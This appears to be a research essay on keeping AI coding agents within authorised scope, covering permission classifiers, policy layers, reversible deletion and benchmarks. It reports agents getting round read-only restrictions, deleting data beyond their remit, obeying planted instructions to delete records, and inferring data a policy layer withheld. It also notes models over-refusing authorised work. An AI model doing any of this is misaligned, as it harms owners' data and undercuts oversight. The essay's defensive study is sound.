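The first outside test of auto mode gave far worse results than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests for routine work on servers and code that were deliberately vague about the target, the risk or how much damage was permitted. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all state-changing actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. For example, when agents couldn't find the usual command for deleting old files, they often edited the file that recorded the system's state. Among the actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

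Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 requests in November with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar tool from Alibaba. The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Looking for the cause, the researchers found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files in a certain range. The benchmark's answer key permits removing only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this.

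Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating whose objects, in which environment and which part of the software, the agent could change. They resubmitted the same actions to the checkers:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

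Stronger models didn't produce a comparable gain. With a larger Claude model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, which the harness counts as a block. In another set of tasks, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134.

So the high miss rates are mostly due to missing instructions. A stranger in the reviewer's place would also have had to guess, while the user would have known which files were hers. However, the added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and a busy user might leave something out or get something wrong.

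Some errors remained even when the rule was plainly visible. Codex's reviewer gives each action separate ratings for authorisation and risk. In 30 cases it rated the authorisation low and the risk medium, and it approved 16 of these, nearly always with a comment that the action was small, limited or reversible. A reviewer that approves actions the user hasn't authorised because the damage looks tolerable limits harm but doesn't enforce the owner's authority.

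Reviewers, like command filters, face the problem that a command's text doesn't reveal its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on this problem in *Shall We Approve?*. In each of 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer the effects before keeping them. Harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins. In a similar case, Caper stopped a database update because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, a sign of lost data.

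Both reviewers in this comparison used an OpenAI model, so the experiment tests auto mode's design and not the classifier Anthropic ships. Caper also can't rehearse a command whose effects lie outside the copy, such as the PocketOS agent's request to Railway.

### Rules, classifiers and people

A fixed rule is the safest of the three when it can express the limit. It gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read it before anything goes wrong. By contrast, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions when the agent first proposed them, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues resubmitted them. But many limits can't be expressed in the available rules. "Never commit secrets", an example from *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), depends on a file's contents, which Claude Code's permission patterns don't inspect.

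A classifier can handle such instructions because it interprets language and context, and it doesn't tire. It makes sense to use one for the calls that remain after fixed rules have blocked the worst. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, reports that engineers at the robotics company Nuro run auto mode but forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder with everything in it.

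People are the worst reviewers in Anthropic's data, yet Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems. The recommendation is consistent with the data if people review occasional requests more carefully than frequent ones. With Auto-review, OpenAI's staff faced about three interruptions in 10,000 actions instead of 720, few enough that a person has time to read each request. It is reasonable to hope that people judge rare, important requests better, but no study covered here has measured how well they do.

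People also know things that no one wrote down, such as which of two invoices Harlow has promised to pay, and they are responsible for the result. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens". A classifier can't be held responsible, so a company that lets one approve deletions still needs a named person who agreed to that.

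That person can decide well only if the request describes the consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. If Railway had asked Crane to confirm "volumeDelete" and a long identifier, he might well have clicked "approve". A prompt saying that the call would delete the production database and every backup he could reach would have been much harder to approve without thinking.

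## Can deletion be made reversible instead of forbidden?

A confirmation prompt stops the agent until somebody answers, even if it spells out the consequences. The owner can instead let the agent delete things but allow only somebody else to make the deletion permanent. This is possible because deletion both takes a resource out of use and destroys its data, and these steps can happen at different times and under different authorities.

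*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly, and an undo command alone doesn't meet them. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. The principal must already have permission to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. By that standard, Crane couldn't reverse the PocketOS deletion, because only Railway could restore the data.

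The common methods differ in what they leave to the agent and in who can still make the loss permanent:

| Method | What the agent can still do | Who or what can make the loss final |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Take the resource out of use | The end of the waiting period, or in some systems a person with a separate permission |
| Versioning | Hide or replace the current version | Anyone who may delete old versions, or an expiry rule |
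| Staged changes | Prepare a deletion | Whoever may commit the changes |
| Snapshots | Delete the original | Anyone who may delete the snapshots |
| Retention lock | Hide the locked version | Nobody before the set date, or only holders of a bypass permission |
| Deletion protection | Nothing, until someone switches it off | Anyone who may both change the resource's settings and delete it |
| Separate backups | Destroy the live data | The backups' own administrators |

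### Railway's 48-hour delay

A soft delete marks a resource as deleted but keeps it restorable for a set time. Railway's *Changelog #0230* announced such a period for whole projects in March 2025, and the company later extended it to volumes. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, when somebody deletes a volume in the dashboard, the system checks that the user is an admin and, if the account has two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor. It then records a deletion date 48 hours ahead and emails the admins. If an admin cancels the deletion, the system clears the date and restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data on disk when the 48 hours are up.

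Railway's API did not delay deletions. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used the API to remove one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently.

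After the PocketOS case, Railway applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. According to Abdelwahab, it now also delays deleting the volume's backups. Crane noticed his loss well within 48 hours, so he could have cancelled the deletion if the delay had been in place.

The delay doesn't seem to cover every way of losing a volume's contents. In May 2026, a customer who had accidentally replaced a database volume asked for help in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The reply pointed to the emailed restoration link in case the customer had deleted the old volume, but offered no similar way to recover the data if the customer had wiped it.

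The delay has also confused people. Railway's API still lists a volume that is awaiting destruction, but the reply to the delete command reports only that the volume is deleted. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon thought the deletion had failed and made five attempts, including attaching the volume to a new service and then deleting the service. In August 2026, alfer-svg described six attempts in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* and asked Railway to delete the volume by hand, warning it not to touch a live production volume with a similar name. Railway's support bot replied in both threads that a deletion had already taken effect, and it told alfer-svg that nobody, including staff, could shorten the wait.

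An agent that checks its own work could make the same mistake and then take more drastic action. Two complaints aren't enough to show how common the confusion is, but the fix meirelon suggested is easy to implement. The reply to the command should state that the volume is "queued for deletion" and how long Railway will keep it.

### Separate permissions to delete and to destroy

Railway's 48 hours run out whether or not anyone has looked at the deletion. According to Microsoft, Key Vault, its service for storing passwords and encryption keys, keeps a deleted item recoverable for 7 to 90 days, with 90 as the default. Destroying the item sooner takes a second operation, called purging, which has its own permission, so a company can let an agent delete keys but let only a trusted colleague purge them. If the company turns on purge protection, which is off by default, even that colleague can't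 purge a key before the period ends.

Recovery from a soft delete can be incomplete. Deleting a vault also removes the role assignments and event subscriptions that depend on it, and restoring the vault doesn't bring them back. The vault's name stays taken until the retention period ends. An agent that tried to delete a vault and recreate it under the same name, as Amazon's agent reportedly did with an environment, would complete the deletion but be unable to recreate the vault until then.

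Versioning in Amazon S3 makes a similar split for files. In a bucket that keeps old versions, a plain delete request leaves the data in place. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains that S3 adds a "delete marker" on top of the object, and anyone who then asks for the object gets the usual error for a missing file. To destroy the data, a caller has to name a particular version, which requires the separate permission that the shop's policy denied. So the shop could turn on versioning and lift its ban on ordinary deletions. Its agent could clear out old reports, and an administrator could restore any that it wrongly deleted or overwrote.

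An expiry rule can still destroy old versions, and so can anyone with permission to delete them. The shop could restrict this further by turning on MFA delete, which lets only the account's root user permanently delete versions or change the versioning setting. According to AWS, the root user must also supply a code from an authentication device. AWS's *How do I turn on MFA delete for my Amazon S3 bucket?* confirms that the agent's ordinary delete requests would still work, because they only add markers.

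### Locks, switches and snapshots

A retention lock blocks deletion of an object version until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for S3. In governance mode, a user with a bypass permission can still delete a locked version by including an override header in the request. AWS's web console adds that header automatically, so an administrator with the permission could override a lock without noticing. In compliance mode, nobody, not even the root user, can delete the version early except by deleting the entire AWS account.

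Neither S3 Object Lock mode stops an agent from hiding a locked file behind a delete marker or a new version, and S3 will report success when it does. Setting a lock can also be an irreversible mistake, because nobody can shorten a compliance lock. An agent with permission to set retention periods could lock many temporary files for ten years and leave the company paying to store them. A bucket policy can prevent this by capping the retention period.

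Deletion protection on RDS, Amazon's managed database service, makes any request to delete the database fail, but AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that a user can switch it off by modifying the database's settings. If an agent's role allows both modification and deletion, it needs only one extra command to get past the protection, and a persistent agent may treat the refusal as another error to fix. The administrator can prevent this by denying the agent permission to modify the database, but then the agent also can't make useful changes such as adding storage.

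Whoever deletes an RDS database also chooses whether to take a final snapshot, which is a copy of the database as it stood, and whether to keep the automatic backups. An agent could skip the snapshot and discard the backups in the same command. A policy layer that checks the command's arguments could refuse any deletion that skips the snapshot.

Manual snapshots survive the deletion. Retained automated backups eventually expire, and AWS's *Retaining automated backups* describes a separate operation that deletes them sooner, so the agent shouldn't have permission for that operation either. As a last resort, AWS support may be able to recover a database for up to six days after the deletion request.

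### Backups that the agent's credential can't reach

A snapshot in the same account as the original offers little protection against a credential that can delete both. Railway warns that its volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume. To guard against deletion, it recommends exporting the database's contents separately.

A provider's mistake can also destroy several copies at once. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. The fund's data was replicated across regions, but that didn't prevent the deletion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), the fund would have lost everything it stored on Google Cloud if it hadn't kept a backup with another company.

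Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes splitting authority over backups between a backup administrator, who runs them, and a security administrator, who owns a separate object called a Resource Guard. The backup administrator needs a temporary role from the security administrator to turn off soft delete for the backups. An organization can also require that role for deleting backup data or shortening how long Azure keeps it. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* explains that without a guard, a single administrator can delete the data immediately. An agent using that administrator's credential could do the same.

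The arrangement works only if the backup administrator has no standing permissions on the guard. Microsoft rates it strongest when the guard is in a different tenant, a separate directory of users and permissions. The arrangement protects only the backups. An agent that can reach the live database can still destroy it, and the company then has to restore an older copy.

AWS's counterpart is a backup vault under a permanent compliance lock. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, the owner can share the vault with other accounts, which can then restore from it, and a group of approvers can grant access from a separate recovery account if an attacker takes over the main one.

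Time limits remain a weakness of reversible deletion. Microsoft's *Enable soft delete and immutable vaults* recommends keeping deleted backups of critical data for at least 90 days, but notes that an attacker can wait that long. An accidental deletion can also become permanent if nobody notices the data is missing before the last copy expires.

### A filesystem that holds changes for review

Soft delete makes a resource disappear at once and delays only its destruction, while staging delays the whole change. Railway's dashboard stages changes by collecting them, showing how they would alter the project, and applying them only when somebody deploys them. Railway's own agent stages its destructive operations this way. The PocketOS agent bypassed this step because it called the API directly.

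Zhong and colleagues applied staging to the files on a user's computer with YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux. All of an agent's commands run on top of it. When a command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new contents to a separate store, and when a command deletes a file, it only marks the path as empty. The agent's later commands run as if the changes had happened, but the original files stay as they were. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and can commit them, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't commit or discard the changes, or alter its own access rules.

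After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files the command created, changed or deleted. An agent that notices a mistake can go back to an earlier snapshot itself. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in a journal, so the agent can return to them if going back was wrong, and the user can see what went wrong.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program that should only have checked code for errors deleted source files. Some commands were short scripts the agent could read, and others were compiled programs without source code. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it spotted and undid the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any. When a supposed code formatter rewrote two source files and deleted two documents, the agent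 restored the earlier snapshot, then read the script and concluded it was destructive.

In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent noted but considered normal. An installer and a repair tool overwrote settings files. The originals were still intact in all three cases because the user hadn't committed any of the changes.

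Nobody knows whether users would have caught those three, since the experiment had no human reviewers. A deletion that looks normal to the agent may also look normal to a tired developer. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues chose that size to make unexpected effects easier to detect. A missing file would be harder to notice in a project with thousands of files.

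The YoloFS evaluation also included 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, while interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. YoloFS needed no permission prompts inside the project folder, because the user could reject any change later. The interruption count excludes this final review, which does not hold up the agent. Codex with its sandbox also averaged 0.4 interruptions and completed every task, but it did not hold back changes to the project's files for review.

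The extra protection added little time. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel and changing it repeatedly, YoloFS ran about as fast as an ordinary filesystem, apart from 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

### Restoring a file without erasing a colleague's work

Restoring a saved copy after an agent's mistake can destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by letting an agent's edit to a text file stand for a while and then undoing it in several ways. Putting back the saved copy worked if nobody else had touched the file, but if a colleague had edited another paragraph in the meantime, it erased her work every time.

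A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, did better. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged so a person could resolve the conflict.

Databases and version control had similar problems. Dropping a table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state, but it also destroyed a row that somebody had since added to the table. In Git, the usual command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) removed a contributor's newer commit and left the agent's in place. These cases show that a database can look exactly as it did before the agent's mistake and still be missing somebody's work, but they were small and deliberately chosen, so they can't show how often restores go wrong.

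A long recovery window helps only up to a point. An owner who restores a whole database 80 days after a bad deletion has to reconcile it with 80 days of new orders, so a prompt notice to a person who will read it is nearly as useful as the window.

### Leaks, payments, outages and the duty to erase

A backup can't undo a disclosure. Once an agent has sent an email or posted a password, the recipients still have the information even if the agent's copy is deleted. YoloFS therefore prompts for permission before an agent reads a sensitive file, rather than relying on undoing the access later.

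A refund can compensate for a payment, but it is a new transaction that may need the recipient's help, and it doesn't reverse anything people did with the money in between. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and finds that undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment, is even rarer.

How much freedom reversibility can give an agent depends on the agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless benchmark runs, drawn largely from office work and customer service, under a policy that would have asked for approval 1,904 times. Letting the agent add to private files without asking, if the system had saved a copy first, removed only one of those requests. Few of the actions in those runs were private file edits, whereas coding agents make such edits frequently.

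Even a fully recoverable deletion can cause an outage. According to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a soft-deleted Railway volume is frozen, and nobody can attach it to a service or browse its files until an admin restores it. Until then, a car-rental clerk can't look up a customer's booking, even though the data still exists. The owner of a system that people depend on from minute to minute may still want to forbid deletion or require approval for it.

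Keeping everything also costs money. AWS charges its normal storage rates for every version of an object, so if an agent rewrites a 10-gigabyte file once an hour, the owner is paying to store about 240 gigabytes after a day. Owners usually respond by setting old versions to expire, which means a mistake can be reversed only if someone notices it before the good version is deleted.

Some data has to be permanently deleted. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay. Hiding a customer's record for 90 days doesn't erase it, and a company that has put the record under a ten-year compliance lock can't erase it during that time without deleting its AWS account. For personal data, the owner needs a shorter window and a named person, rather than the agent, who can purge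 a record before the window ends.

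## Do policy layers keep agents within bounds better than instructions do?

An owner who can't rely on undoing a deletion has to prevent it, either by telling the agent what not to do or by having software outside the model, called a policy layer, block the call. In the main experiment that compares the two, agents with only written rules made forbidden changes in 5.5% of trials, while agents that also worked behind a policy layer made none. But agents behind the layer completed less of the requested work, and most of the failures were disclosures of data rather than destruction.

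### How agents behave when nothing stops them

AuthorizationBench tests what agents do when the software doesn't stop them from going beyond the user's instructions. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done so. They turned each case into a task, then made 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each of the 286 tasks specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions would go too far. The agent can always finish without those actions. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal to go too far.

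Four models attempted every task in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. A language model then checked each run for the listed actions, and a person who reviewed 100 runs agreed with 97 of its verdicts. The overall rate of unauthorised actions was 19.2%. It ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

Every task puts the agent under some pressure to overstep, so the 19.2% is not a forecast for ordinary use. It may be too low for these tasks, because the judge looked only for the actions on the list.

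More reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate of unauthorised actions, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Completing the task didn't mean an agent had stayed within bounds, since 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorised action.

Agents also weren't much more careful when overstepping would do damage. In 91 pairs of matched tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm, such as lost data or money, and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, led agents to overstep more often than planted instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%).

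Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. The agents decided for themselves whether to ask, and a model that asks may be more cautious in general. Asking also couldn't have prevented the first overstep in 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked and overstepped, because in those 214 it asked only afterwards.

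### What a written rule achieves

Many of these tasks left the agent to infer the limit, and stating it can help a great deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 76 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, with and without a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. With the model GLM-4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of tasks without the paragraph and in none with it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 15.8% to 3.9%. However, the researchers had picked these 76 tasks by hand, and in a larger set that varied other features too, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

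Some models break even a clear rule. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), agents ran into a read-only source file and got around the restriction in 87–94% of cases. When a rule against editing such files or changing their permissions was added to the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped getting around the restriction, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 cases. In one case, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and then looked for a way around it.

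Longer policies create more opportunities for error. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to provoke policy violations. The model broke the policy in over 98% of episodes when it hadn't received the policy, and in 13–15% when the policy was in its prompt. A separate model trained to check each call reduced the rate to about 8%.

A confirmation step is no stronger than an instruction if the model can complete it by itself. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that deleted a note only if the call included "confirm=true". The list of notes contained planted text telling the agent to delete some tax records as well. Even when the text didn't mention the flag, models that tried to obey the planted instruction set the flag and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts.

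Qu and colleagues also compared products, but the comparison gives only limited support to outside controls because the products differ in many ways besides whether they ask before continuing. OpenHands, which they describe as asking, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, while three more permissive products did so in 5.4–27.7% and completed about as many tasks. In AuthorizationBench, however, OpenHands overstepped in 18.1% of runs, hardly less than the other two harnesses. Yao and colleagues found that it has no approval step by default for ordinary calls to outside tools, so the low rate may depend on how Qu and colleagues set it up.

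### Adding a policy layer to the same written rules

A better test gives the same agents the same tasks and changes only the enforcement. Millstone and colleagues ran such a test with a prototype of the policy layer they had formally modeled. Their agents worked with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track projects and support requests. The experiment used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) and repeated each of 71 tasks three times under 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, one group of agents had six written rules about handling data, and the other had the same rules plus the policy layer.

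The researchers used three main measures:

- A recorded failure means that the log shows protected data reaching the model, an exact protected value in the answer, or a forbidden change in the system behind the tools.
- A task is fulfilled if a language model acting as judge finds that the agent did what the user asked, even if the policy should have stopped it.
- A run is safe and useful if the agent completed permitted work without a recorded failure, and the judge found that the answer gave away no protected fact.

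| Outcome | No written rules | Written rules | Written rules and policy layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

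The written rules made the agents' answers much more discreet but barely changed what the agents read and did. The policy layer worked almost as well without the rules as with them. With Sonnet, recorded failures fell to 1.0% under the layer alone and to zero when the rules were added.

The drop from 57.6% to 0.2% makes instructions look worse than they are, because most of the recorded failures consist of protected data reaching the model, which an instruction can't prevent. When an agent opens a record it is allowed to read, every field enters its context unless a policy layer removes it first.

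The row on forbidden changes is the relevant one for authority to destroy. Its 5.5% amounts to about 46 trials, and Millstone and colleagues don't report how many of them, if any, were deletions. The write control they tested restricts which fields of an existing record an agent may change.

The zero in that row is also unsurprising, because the layer blocks the same forbidden changes that the score counts, so a correct policy in working software should produce a figure near zero. It confirms that the software worked on these simulated systems. The 5.5% is more informative, since it measures how often agents with written rules still went wrong.

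Millstone and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result, and they chose tasks in which the policy would matter. They did fix the tasks and scoring before the run, and they released the transcripts. But the limits differed in content as well as form. The agents had six rules about data, while the layer's policies specified particular operations, records and fields. More specific instructions might have narrowed the gap.

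### Why the main estimate is 41.2 points

The raw gap in recorded failures is 57.4 percentage points, but Millstone and colleagues' main estimate is 41.2 (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). They built the 71 tasks from 35 scenarios, of which 23 have one task each and the largest has 12. The raw figures count every trial equally, so the largest scenario has 12 times the weight of a single-task one. Because tasks from the same scenario are not independent evidence, the researchers based the main estimate on the average result within each scenario and weighted all scenarios equally.

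In the experiment, the weighted reduction is lower than the raw one because the layer tended to make more difference in scenarios with many tasks. For example, if a layer prevented a failure in all 12 tasks of one scenario and made no difference in the only task of another, the raw reduction would be 12/13, or about 92 points, while the weighted reduction would be the average of 100 and 0, which is 50. Across the 34 scenarios with usable results, the layer did better than written rules alone in 23, tied in 11 and did worse in none.

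The estimate is fairly robust. It ranges from 33.8 points under the worst-case assumption about the unfinished trials to 43.1 under the best-case assumption. Leaving out the trials affected by the fault in the simulated search gives 40.5.

### What got past the layer

On Sonnet, Millstone and colleagues also tried a reviewer, a second model that read each message the agent wrote and could replace it. With the reviewer, 58.6% of cases had recorded failures, compared with none under the policy layer. The reviewer read each message only after the data had reached the agent and any forbidden change had taken effect. It also required 930 extra model calls and sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. The result is weak evidence about classifiers such as Claude Code's, which judge an action before it runs.

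The layer didn't stop every disclosure. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full layer, the agent's answer contained an email address that the layer had withheld. The agents had worked out the addresses from people's names and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent searched the hidden email field for fragments of names and reported how many records matched, which revealed part of what the layer was hiding. The log recorded no failure because no protected value had passed through the layer.

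For deletion, the closest equivalent to these leaks is a permitted operation that has the same effect as a forbidden one. The match isn't exact, because an agent can't delete a record by guessing.

### The cost in lost work

The share of tasks fulfilled fell by about 18 points when Millstone and colleagues added the layer. Much of the drop was intentional. The policy required the layer to deny ten of the 71 tasks, hold two for approval, narrow 54 and let five through unchanged. Agents fulfilled none of the denied or held tasks, 71.7% of the narrowed ones and 90.0% of the unchanged ones. If agents with written rules alone had fulfilled all 12 of the denied and held tasks, losing them would explain about 17 of the 18 points, and otherwise less. In practice, the two held tasks might succeed if a person approved them.

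Five tasks are far too few to show how often a policy layer obstructs legitimate work. In an ordinary job, most calls would presumably be legitimate.

The share of runs that were both safe and useful rose by 21.8 points in the weighted estimate, or 19.1 according to a second judge. This measure favours the policy layer by definition, because no run counts as safe if protected data reached the model. A company that wants to prevent deletion but doesn't mind its agent reading the data would gain less from the layer.

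Tests on customer-service tasks suggest a smaller loss in task completion. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. Agents completed more airline tasks with the checks than without them, but slightly fewer retail tasks. On airline tasks where the checks blocked nothing, agents did no worse than without them. As with FORGE, blocking a wrong change can help an agent pass these tests.

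Instructions, too, reduce how much work agents complete. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a prompt telling agents to stop and ask before they changed anything outside the system or anything the user hadn't named. On 115 tasks, GPT-5.4's violation rate fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share of goals it met fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Two other models showed a similar trade-off. Models can be too cautious even without such a prompt. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which they often refused authorised actions that looked risky.

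A policy layer that asks a person to approve doubtful calls interrupts users. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 popular applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval by default. If every application asked before using any tool not labelled as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But users would also face prompts in 82.6% of the pairs that involve a harmless tool, up from 32.5%, which would worsen approval fatigue.

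### What a trial on deletion would have to measure

A fair test would give the same agents the same limit on deletion, once as an instruction and once as a rule in a policy layer. Some tasks would need to include authorised deletions, so that researchers could count both the unauthorised deletions that happened and the authorised ones that the layer blocked. They would also need to count overwriting and check what data was still lost after the owner tried to restore it.

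*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. The researchers ran 9,468 trials in which small open-weight models worked on an imaginary shop's data in nine database systems. One task was to free disk space at once, "whatever is taking the most room". The researchers marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They counted a trial as a loss if a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after they had used the system's own recovery features. They compared the default account, which often had full powers, with a restricted one based mostly on the vendor's advice.

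With default accounts, permanent loss ranged from none in 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. The restricted account reduced the rate on PostgreSQL from 13.7% to 5.1%, but most of that improvement came from protecting a backup copy of the orders table. One task told the agent to remove everything not on a list that omitted the backup, so an agent that dropped the backup was following its instructions. If only original records count, the rate on PostgreSQL was 4.9% with either account.

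The restricted account helped most where it blocked the command that did the damage. On Valkey, a database that keeps its data in memory, nearly all losses of original records came from commands that empty a whole database. The restricted account couldn't run them, and those losses fell from 11.1% to zero. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, it couldn't drop or truncate tables but could still delete rows. In the disk-space task, after a command was refused, agents deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

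Kaya and colleagues also tested a simple policy layer, a list of forbidden command patterns, but without an agent. A script made the same set of mistakes on several databases. For five of the nine kinds of mistake, the table gives the share of data-losing cases that each protection prevented:

| Mistake | Cases | Restricted account | Forbidden patterns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
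| Deleting many rows | 12 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same people wrote the patterns and the mistakes, so the middle columns are not a fair comparison. The last row is more informative. The clean-up command was an ordinary one that the account was allowed to run, and its text matched no forbidden pattern. A rule that looked up the table's environment, like the one for staging volumes, could have stopped it.

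A sandbox test in Leong's *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) shows the same limit. An outside monitor blocked every deletion beyond the agent's permitted scope, but in 31 of 42 trials it allowed wrong deletions within that scope.

No study seems to have directly compared instructions with policy layers on deletion yet. One of Kaya and colleagues' tasks mentions a code freeze, but they didn't run it with and without that instruction, and they never tested an agent with the forbidden patterns enforced. They have published their test software, so another group could add both conditions. That group would also need stronger models, because the small ones Kaya and colleagues tested completed only 8–26% of ordinary tasks on three of the nine systems with the default account.
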